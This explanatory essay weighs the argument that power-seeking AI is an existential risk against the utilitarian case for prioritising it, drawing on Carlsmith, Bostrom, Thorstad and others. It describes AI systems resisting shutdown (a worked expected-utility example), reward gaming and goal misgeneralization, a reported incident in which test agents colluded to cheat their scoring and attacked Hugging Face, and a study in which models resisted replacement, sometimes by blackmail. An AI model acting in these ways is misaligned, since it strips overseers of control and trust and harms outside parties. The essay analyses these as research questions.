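# The case that AI is dangerous and the utilitarian case for making it a priority

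## The two arguments and the terms they share

People often combine two arguments into a single case for worrying about artificial intelligence, but a person can accept either one without the other. The danger argument is that capable AI systems that pursue goals could disempower or kill humanity. The priority argument is that reducing this risk should come before other uses of money, effort or political attention, and the version discussed here is utilitarian, which means roughly that it judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce for everyone. A parent who expects AI to kill her children can fear it without any theory about the value of distant generations. A utilitarian who expects AI to stay harmless may rank engineered pandemics first, for the same moral reasons that lead other utilitarians to prioritize AI.

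These arguments use three kinds of premises: predictive premises about what would happen, evaluative premises about how bad it would be, and comparative premises about what should come first. Evidence about AI systems bears directly on the predictions, but it cannot by itself settle how bad an outcome is or how it ranks against other problems such as malaria.

### The danger argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an unusually explicit version, with 2070 as its deadline. Shortened, it runs:

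1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that make plans with an accurate picture of what power would gain them. (Predictive.)
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (Predictive.)
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. (Predictive.)
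4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. (Predictive.)
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (Predictive.)
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. (Evaluative.)

Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put rough probabilities on all six and got a combined estimate of about 5% in April 2021, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and others who have looked at the question largely disagree with one another.

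The systems in this argument are goal-directed agents, meaning that they select actions by the expected effect on their goals, whatever those goals are. For example, a chess program may give up its queen to force checkmate without evaluating whether winning at chess is good. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, sometimes call such an agent a "consequentialist" and describe its preferences numerically with a "utility function". Moral philosophy also uses both terms, which causes confusion. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes a utility function, which can represent a particular agent's preferences over outcomes, from an ethical evaluation, which concerns the value that outcomes really merit. Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on utility functions.

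The usual explanation for why such agents would want power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying operational and gaining resources. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, divides the argument into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy them. Answering these questions doesn't require a view on how many future people there could be or how much they matter.

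Only Carlsmith's last premise needs a value judgement. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A plague that killed nine people in ten would not qualify if the survivors recovered and rebuilt, but a permanent world dictatorship might, even if it killed nobody. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether the definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. Carlsmith points out that if any drastic fall in the expected value of the future counts, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could, oddly, be an existential catastrophe.

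The value judgement is harder to avoid with AI than with an asteroid. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which might include AI systems that replaced us. In his example of such a future going wrong, machines take over from biological minds but lack consciousness, so nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. He classes this as "flawed realization", a category he says is defined by values as well as descriptive facts. Someone could therefore accept every prediction in the argument but deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe, perhaps because they expect the successor systems to be happy or to pursue worthwhile ends. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems would come to share good goals just because those goals are right. He adds that his concern is with losing control unintentionally; humanity might one day choose to share power with AI.

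The argument requires only a weak moral premise, though. Most people who have never heard of utilitarianism would agree that the permanent subjugation or death of everyone is a disaster. Carlsmith says he is not addressing what could be done about the risk, or how work on it compares with work on other issues.

### The moral terms

Arguing that preventing a disaster should come first requires more terms than arguing that it would be a disaster. Moral philosophers developed these additional terms mostly without AI in mind.

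Consequentialism is the theory that whether an act is right depends only on the value of its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a broken promise. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of the harm it will do to other people, not because the promise was made.

Total utilitarianism is the consequentialist theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. It counts every being equally, including beings who exist only because of our choice. If we could measure wellbeing in units, ten people with 5 units each would have 50 in total, and twenty people with 3 units each would have 60. A total utilitarian would prefer the group of twenty, even though each person in it is less happy.

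That preference depends on an impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. If a couple decide against having a child who would have had a happy life, they have deprived no one on the person-affecting view, but an impersonal view counts the absence of that life as a loss, even though nobody suffers it. The choice of view therefore determines whether the loss from extinction includes the generations who would have followed. Bostrom (2003) observes in *Astronomical Waste* that almost any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people are born. In practice, the person-affecting view therefore comes close to counting only people alive today.

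An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. Insurers routinely make this kind of calculation without committing to any moral theory. People dispute the further claim that one should always choose the option with the highest expected value, even when nearly all of that value comes from a very unlikely outcome.

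Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. A longtermist choosing a site for nuclear waste will care about a leak in the year 5000 as well as a leak next year. The *Glossary of Terms* from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, reduces the view to three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse. Only the first premise is a moral claim; the other two are predictions, so someone could accept the first while doubting that anyone can reliably influence events centuries ahead. Critics tend to define longtermism more strongly. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines it as the view that far-future effects should dominate present concerns in decisions, which fits strong longtermism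 but not the milder view.

### The priority argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the priority argument in its original utilitarian form, often known as the astronomical waste argument because of the vast number of possible lives it treats as at stake. The paper concerns existential risk in general. Applied to AI, the reasoning needs something like these premises:

1. AI has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe. (Predictive, apart from the word "catastrophe".)
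2. Something people can do now would lower that chance, at least slightly. (Predictive.)
3. If humanity survives, far more people could live worthwhile lives in the future than are alive today. (Predictive, apart from "worthwhile".)
4. A future life counts as much as a present one, even when our choices determine whether anyone lives it, and the value of lives adds up. (Evaluative.)
5. Where resources are limited, the use with the greatest expected value should come first. (Comparative.)
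6. No other use of the same resources has as much expected value. (Comparative.)

The conclusion of the utilitarian case is that reducing AI risk should come first. The danger argument supports only the first premise of that case, and the other premises have to be defended separately. Even a very high probability of catastrophe would not justify the conclusion if nobody knew how to lower that probability.

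The priority argument's moral assumptions are mainly the claim about future lives and the rule about expected value. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom presents the first as a simplifying assumption that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether it already exists. He says the assumption could be relaxed. Total utilitarians accept it in full, but so might someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty for their own sake, provided that more of these is better and that they don't count for much less if they come later. So the argument does not strictly require utilitarianism, although utilitarians reach its conclusion most directly.

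The conclusion is weaker on a person-affecting view than on an impersonal one. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that sudden extinction would deprive each of the roughly six billion people then alive of an average of perhaps 40 years of life. He put this loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern", unless living people had some prospect of surviving to enjoy a future in space. Ten years later he conceded that, although many moral outlooks support reducing existential risk, the priority it deserves may vary substantially among them.

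### Why the arguments became linked

The two arguments share terms in large part because Bostrom wrote both the founding paper of the priority argument and much of the early literature on the danger argument, including a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bales and colleagues cite that 2012 paper and the book, along with earlier work by Steve Omohundro, when they explain why AI systems might seek power.

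The Future of Humanity Institute, a small institute that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, worked on both the technical problem of AI alignment and the moral case for caring about it. Its seed money was a small part of James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* names Elon Musk and the European Research Council among its later funders. When the institute closed in April 2024, its farewell statement listed ideas it had helped to start, including existential risk, longtermism, AI alignment and effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

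Toby Ord, a philosopher there, brought the two together for a general audience in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century, and he argued that safeguarding humanity's long-term potential is among the great moral tasks of our time. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community that formed around these ideas, describes other channels that spread them, including career advice, web forums and prize competitions.

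Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Carlsmith wrote his report, made a similar change. It kept its AI grants in a portfolio called "Longtermism", which it later renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks" on the grounds that these risks could threaten many people in the near future too. Barnes (2023), in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, guessed that this and similar changes were almost entirely for public relations. Whatever the motive, the new name shows that a funder can describe the same AI grants without mentioning distant generations. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, complains that many former effective altruists have gone further, and now identify only as people working on AI safety and think the philosophy has served its purpose.

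This history helps explain why critics read the danger argument as utilitarian. It does not show that their reading is correct, because two arguments can have the same author and funder but rest on different premises.

### An example programme

A single stipulated case makes it easier to see what each moral premise contributes. Suppose that a programme costs $10 billion over ten years and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the arithmetic is short:

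8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives

$10,000,000,000 ÷ 800,000 = $12,500 per expected life

These figures are assumptions, not estimates. Nobody has measured what $10 billion of safety work would achieve, and Carlsmith's percentages are estimates of the danger, not of how much spending would reduce it. If the true reduction were a tenth of the one assumed here, the cost would be $125,000 per expected life saved. The example also substitutes death for disempowerment because deaths are simpler to count.

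The figure of 800,000 expected lives is an average, not the size of a group the programme would rescue. The programme has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people, and otherwise makes no difference to whether everyone dies. For each person, it reduces the risk of being killed by AI by 1 in 10,000, at a cost of $1.25 per head. These figures all describe the same programme, but a moral theory based on comparing individuals one at a time may lead to a quite different judgement of it than a theory based on adding everyone up.

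The sum leaves out all future generations, whom a total utilitarian would include and someone with a person-affecting view would mostly leave out. The discussion below applies each moral view to this same programme and these same figures. The stipulation is that the danger is real and that the money reduces it, so any remaining disagreement about the programme must come from the evaluative and comparative premises.

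## What the danger argument claims about AI behaviour

The example programme assumes that AI might kill everyone. People usually think so because of what they predict a capable system would do in pursuit of almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with harmless goals may not be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These drives need not involve feelings like hunger. A company has a drive to cut its costs in the same sense, even if nobody who works there enjoys cutting them.

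Omohundro's list starts with self-improvement. He predicts that a goal-seeking system will tend to model its own operation and make itself better at reaching its goals. As it improves, it will tend to clarify those goals and represent them as an economic utility function. He also expects it to tend to protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He describes what would happen by default and allows for exceptions, such as systems that would want to change their own utility functions. He ends by discussing how designers could use these insights to build AI that leads to a good future.

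Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divided the reasoning into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely. But it does mean we can't assume that any system clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be good.

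Bales and colleagues point out that Bostrom's case depends on treating intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. They describe an objection from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who think an AI would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals and revise them. Müller and Cannon argue that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues are not convinced, because people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

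Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, starts from the claim that certain means, such as money, help with a wide range of goals. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI with the goal of proving theorems could spend money on research assistants or computing power. The claim doesn't cover every goal, since an AI with the goal of doing nothing would have little use for money. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these widely useful means, and most of the later dispute is about that inference.

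### Three agents and an off switch

Suppose that one AI system has the goal of filling an order for paperclips, another of keeping a promise and a third of curing a patient. Each has a 0.9 probability of reaching its goal if it keeps running. If its operators shut it down the probability is 0.1, because somebody else might finish the job. We can describe all three agents' preferences by giving success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0:

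Keeps running: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

Shuts down: (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.1

All three agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, although none of their goals mentions survival.

The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary. If we replaced them with 50 and 20, the totals would be 47 and 23, and the agents would make the same choice. A utility of 1 in both cases doesn't mean that a box of paperclips is as valuable as a patient's recovery. The numbers also don't measure wellbeing, which a total utilitarian would need to add up across different people, so "utility" here doesn't refer to utilitarianism, although some critics read it that way.

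Having a reason to avoid shutdown is also different from resisting it. Suppose that an attempt to resist succeeds with probability q, and that the agent has a further preference against defying its operators, with a weight of c on the same scale:

Complies: 0.1

Resists: 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) − c = 0.1 + 0.8q − c

The agent resists only if 0.8q is greater than c, where q is the probability that resistance succeeds. Suppose c is 0.3. If resistance would succeed one time in four, the agent complies, because 0.8q is only 0.2. If the agent becomes more capable and would succeed three times in four, it resists with the same values, because 0.8q is now 0.6. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger system with the same values would behave.

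If c is above 0.8, however, the agent complies no matter how capable it becomes. A strict rule against defying operators would have the same effect, because the agent wouldn't consider resisting. The arithmetic doesn't show how large c would be in a real system or whether such a rule would hold, since both depend on how people build and train the system.

### What each of Carlsmith's premises needs

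Carlsmith makes this reasoning part of a longer argument with six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports two of them. Power-Seeking draws on the idea that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty draws on the idea that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

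People who reject any of the first five premises usually give factual reasons. Some doubt Possibility because they think nobody will be able to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Bales and colleagues report Eric Drexler's argument that people can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense and would benefit from doing so. If he is right, the case for Incentives is weaker. But competition between companies and between governments could push developers to deploy risky systems. A system might also appear safe during development and become dangerous only after deployment.

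The evidence for Alignment Difficulty comes partly from small experiments. Bales and colleagues describe a system that its designers rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle indefinitely, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. In another experiment, the reward was correct, but the system learned a goal that worked only in the situations it had trained on. It collected shields to protect itself from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were none. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

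AI systems that try to disempower people would also have to succeed. They might succeed because they are far more capable than people, or because software is easy to copy and there could be a great many of them. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as a military would if it gave AI control of its drones. But Thorstad cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many cases would fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

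The reasons for denying Catastrophe are moral. Thorstad lists a few: that creating people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, and that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are. The last reason is especially hard for total utilitarians to dismiss because they count every being equally, so a utilitarian premise can support doubting Catastrophe as well as accepting it. Someone who believes that each person has a right not to be killed or subjugated can object to the takeover more simply, without estimating how happy the machines would be.

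### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals. His objection is that people use the phrase "instrumental convergence" for claims of three different strengths:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
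- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The danger argument depends on something close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but familiar examples support only Goal Realization. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would commit a serious crime to get it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Many would find such control unappealing even if someone offered it to them.

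Proponents usually close the gap by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals their designers didn't intend or wouldn't want. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweighed that harm. In the shutdown example, either c would be too small or the gain from defiance would be too large.

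Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, describes a well-known example of such a failure. A superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to test its drugs. Thorstad thinks the example depends on an outdated picture of programmers writing a single crude goal into a machine. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and understand a good deal about what people mean by a request. When he gave GPT-4o the cancer goal and asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

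Thorstad makes the same point about goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that flaws like this will occur, but says that no known example comes close to the degree of failure the danger argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

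Some researchers have tried to replace these informal examples with mathematical proofs. Most of the proofs build on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who represent an agent's situation as a set of states and work out what the agent would do under many different assignments of value to those states.

In a simplified version, an agent can either shut itself down, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of them the highest value is in the room. If the room had nine states, the highest value would be there in nine cases out of ten. Most assignments of value therefore favour keeping options open over shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They also conjecture that when an agent values later rewards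 nearly as much as immediate ones, its best strategy will tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad first objects that the proof isn't about catastrophe. In the model, "power" means being well placed to achieve goals in general, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales or help humanity. Avoiding shutdown also isn't the same as taking control. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

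The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there. An intelligent agent would presumably notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another. But then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, which undermines the original argument about shutdown too.

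Finally, he objects to treating every possible set of values as one that an agent might easily have had. A man who helps an old woman across the street could, mathematically, have had the opposite values and robbed her. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out decent, and the number of crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Upbringing shapes people's values, and training shapes those of AI systems, so counting the values an agent could have tells us little about which ones it is likely to have. This seems right, so the theorems give the danger argument little support without evidence about training.

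### How defenders can reply

The most direct reply is that the danger argument doesn't need a claim about a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If companies deploy many powerful systems, a rare failure could be enough. But this reply makes the Disempowerment premise harder to defend, because if most systems behave well, people would have more help in stopping the few that don't.

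Defenders can also say that the bank example assumes what is in question, because it relies on Thorstad's scruples and an AI system might not have any. A model's good answers about morality show that it can recognize the right response, but not that it would act on it when doing so conflicts with its task. For the same reason, a conversation with GPT-4o about an imaginary cancer project is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do with real tools.

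A further reply is that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may be true even if, as Thorstad concludes, the leading arguments do not establish it. Bales and colleagues suggest reading arguments for catastrophic risk as attempts to show that it is plausible, not certain or even very probable. Someone who puts the risk at a few per cent, as Carlsmith first did, can accept that the arguments do not prove it. But Thorstad has a fair point that governments and funders have given this risk unprecedented attention and should want a correspondingly strong argument for it.

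Bales and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the goals real systems will have, not on a random sample of all possible goals, and that both sides lack evidence about those real goals. This counts against Turner's style of argument, but also against Gallow's, since his negative results assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random. Bales and colleagues add that people might deliberately give a system the goal of seeking power, in which case the danger wouldn't depend on instrumental convergence.

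The two sides disagree about what follows from "useful", what a theorem proves and what training does to a system. These are questions of logic and fact, but the answers affect priorities. Thorstad says that if AI catastrophe is less likely than longtermists think, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. This point is separate from his work on how much the future is worth.

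### Whether AI systems are maximizers

The agents in the shutdown example calculate expected utility exactly, and real systems might not resemble them. One reason to expect that they will comes from "coherence arguments", which go back to Omohundro and others. Suppose that a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. Anyone could keep offering it these swaps until it had no money left. According to these arguments, an agent can be manipulated in this way unless it behaves like an expected utility maximizer. Advanced AI systems, the argument goes, will not be open to such manipulation, so they will be maximizers.

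Bales and colleagues report that Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley have each challenged this, partly because avoiding manipulation is less directly connected to maximizing expected utility than simple versions of the argument assume. For example, the trader could keep its circular preferences and still save its money by following a rule against paying to get back anything it had already given up.

The argument may also prove too little, because coherence alone doesn't tell us whether a system will be dangerous. We could describe a system that always obeys its operators as maximizing a utility function that gives the top score to obedience, but that system wouldn't resist being switched off. A dangerous maximizer has preferences about the state of the world, such as how many paperclips there are, and will take whatever route leads to the state it prefers.

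Carlsmith's argument relies more on the usefulness of systems that have goals and plan how to achieve them. These systems are good at complicated tasks, so developers might build them on purpose, or training might produce them unintentionally. Such a planner can be an imperfect maximizer. In the example, the agent only has to prefer success to failure and see that shutdown makes failure more likely.

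AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models reason well without seeming to maximize anything, because they learned by imitating human text and picked up roughly human goals along with human reasoning. The essay, co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, also repeats his argument that an AI might avoid creating a more powerful successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. If so, the drive to self-improvement is weaker than Omohundro supposed, though other drives may remain.

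Salib and his co-author don't think this removes the danger. Reasoning models are trained further with rewards for correct answers to difficult problems, much as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero learned by optimizing for victory. This extra training could move them away from human-like goals. Even AI systems with human-like goals could be dangerous, since humans fight wars over scarce resources. On this last view, a catastrophe requires competition and mistrust but doesn't require the AI to be a maximizer.

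### The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about real agents. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to complete as intended. Hundreds of the agents found a way to communicate, cooperated on ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

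The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. This is evidence against treating a model's moral understanding as a sign that it will behave well.

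The incident also supports the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. The agents had an ordinary goal, passing a test. Nobody told them to break into another company's systems, but they sought access and information because these looked useful for passing the test.

It is much weaker evidence for convergence across different goals, because the agents all had nearly the same goal. They also exchanged ideas and ran on a small number of models, so the hundreds of participants were not independent cases. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on self-preservation. The main findings describe agents trying to beat a scoring system, not to gain lasting control over people, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have caused more harm in other circumstances. The investigators also had to leave much of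 the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

### AI systems with other moral values

Giving an AI moral rules instead of something to maximize would not necessarily make it safer. If the promise-keeping agent's goal is that a promise be kept, it has the same reason to avoid shutdown as the agent that makes paperclips. A rule that it must never break its own promises is different, since it might forbid lying or stealing for the sake of a good result. But if the agent has promised a customer to finish a job by Friday, shutting it down on Thursday would make it break its word. Rules against lying and killing would not stop it from copying itself to another computer first. A rule that it must always accept shutdown would prevent that, but this rule is a safety measure that few moral theories contain.

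Good character may not be enough either. For *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models to follow three "constitutions", or written sets of principles. The virtuous constitution drew on Aristotle's ethics and called for honesty, temperance and justice, along with autonomy, a sense of self-worth and the pursuit of excellence. The subordinate constitution drew on his notorious account of the "natural slave" and required the model to obey humans and accept the purposes they set. The generic constitution was a mixed list of principles for being helpful and harmless.

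The researchers began with a model that simply tried to be helpful. A model working from one of the constitutions criticized and rewrote its answers, and the researchers used the rewrites as training examples. They did most of this with Mistral-7B, a small model, and repeated the main tests with the larger Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large. In some experiments they instead started from a model with generic safety training and tried to convert it to one of the other two constitutions.

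The researchers then measured dispositions that they thought would make a far more capable system more dangerous to humanity. In one test, they asked models whether they would endorse each of 779 statements on subjects such as gaining power and escaping human oversight. In another, a person with apparent authority pressed the model over several messages to give up something, such as control of a process. In a third, the researchers gave the model an inbox of office email from which it learned, for example, that its employer planned to replace it. They recorded how often it acted against the decision.

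Del Pinal and colleagues found that the virtuous models gave significantly more risky answers on the statements than the others at every level of training, and the subordinate models gave the fewest. Converting a generic model to the virtuous constitution increased its risky answers, converting it to the subordinate one reduced them, and extra generic training made no significant difference. The virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones in behavioural tests.

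The pattern reversed when the researchers tested whether people could misuse the models for things like making weapons or harassing someone. The virtuous models refused more reliably, while the subordinate ones were the least safe of the three. An obedient AI is easier to control but also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

The paper's title overstates its results. A desire to become more creative and a willingness to disagree with experts both count toward the risk score. The email test counted a model as acting against the decision whether it blackmailed its managers or only asked them to reconsider. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what ultimate goals such systems would have, and that virtuous AI would not inevitably try to harm people.

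This isn't good evidence for instrumental convergence either. The virtuous constitution explicitly encouraged autonomy and self-worth, so models may have endorsed independence because they were trained to value it, not because they worked out that it would help them reach some other goal. An account of virtue with more emphasis on humility might have produced different results. The experiment does show that training on values that are neither utilitarian nor obviously sinister can make a model less willing to accept human control. Since none of the constitutions was utilitarian, we can't tell from the experiment whether utilitarian values would make a model more or less resistant.

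## Why critics read the danger argument as utilitarian

When critics call the fear of AI utilitarian or longtermist, they may be objecting to the argument's vocabulary, its picture of a machine that maximizes one quantity regardless of the harm, the movements that spread it, or its definition of "existential catastrophe". These objections call for different responses. Rewording the argument would deal with the vocabulary, for example, but a problem with the movements that spread it might mean that the usual estimates of the risk are too high.

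### The vocabulary

AI researchers have long taken their idea of a rational agent from decision theory, which tells an agent to maximize expected utility. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this theory is normative. It describes how rational people should choose, and real people often choose differently. So the claim that a rational AI would resist shutdown can sound like approval. The word "utility" adds to the confusion, because utilitarians have associated it with happiness since the eighteenth century.

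Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it would realize it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that killing all humans has "negative utility", or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the answer depends on whose utility we mean. For a system that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone made no difference to the number of wins, it would have a utility of exactly zero. We could instead define utility roughly as a classical utilitarian would, as the total pleasure minus suffering of all sentient beings. The AI might then agree that killing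 everyone would reduce utility, but it would have no reason to care.

We can also leave out the word "utility" and still predict that the AI will have a reason to avoid being switched off. So the word explains why people misunderstand the argument, but it is not a reason to reject it.

Some critics object to the word "want" instead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win, and treat the question as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that the answer affects what we should predict, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines will one day have minds. This would be a serious objection if true, but it has nothing to do with utilitarianism. It also needs an example of dangerous behaviour that only a conscious system could produce, since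 Stockfish beats its opponents whether or not it wants to.

### The maximizer as a self-portrait

Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people who feared AI for his 2017 book *To Be a Machine*. In his newspaper essay *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he recalls Bostrom's story of an AI that works for a stationery company and turns all available matter, including living things, into paperclips or the means of making them. He didn't believe the story, but it fascinated him as a way of thinking about the rationalist mindset in Silicon Valley, which he thought could become a kind of madness when people took it to extremes.

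O'Connell criticizes rationalism, but the criticism extends easily to utilitarian ethics. A crude utilitarian also tries to increase a single quantity and recognizes no limit on the means. People who already believe that ideal moral reasoning consists of maximizing something may expect a superior mind to be a maximizer, and on this reading they are projecting their own ethics onto the machine.

That may be why the paperclip story seemed natural to the people who told it. But that doesn't mean the danger depends on their ethics, because they tell the story as a warning about a mind whose values they don't share. If the danger did depend on their ethics, it would also disappear when the machine had some other kind of goal, and the promise-keeping agent in the shutdown example shows that it can remain.

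Projection could still have distorted the prediction by making single-minded maximizing look like the normal form of intelligence. Whether it is normal is a factual question, and some evidence suggests it isn't. But some of the danger would remain even without single-minded maximizing, because not all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were single-minded about their own tests.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

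Müller and Cannon have a more exact complaint about the imagined machine. They reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.)
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

These critics accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has been given. If the meaning changes this way, the conclusion doesn't follow.

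Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to devote her life to counting grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, and a far better mind could presumably do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, and it is unclear how getting better at chess would make it dangerous. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expressed the doubt about the second premise less technically in a 2024 interview, when she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values.

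Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but its only standard for judging alternatives would be that same goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal leads to, and would usually keep the goal it has.

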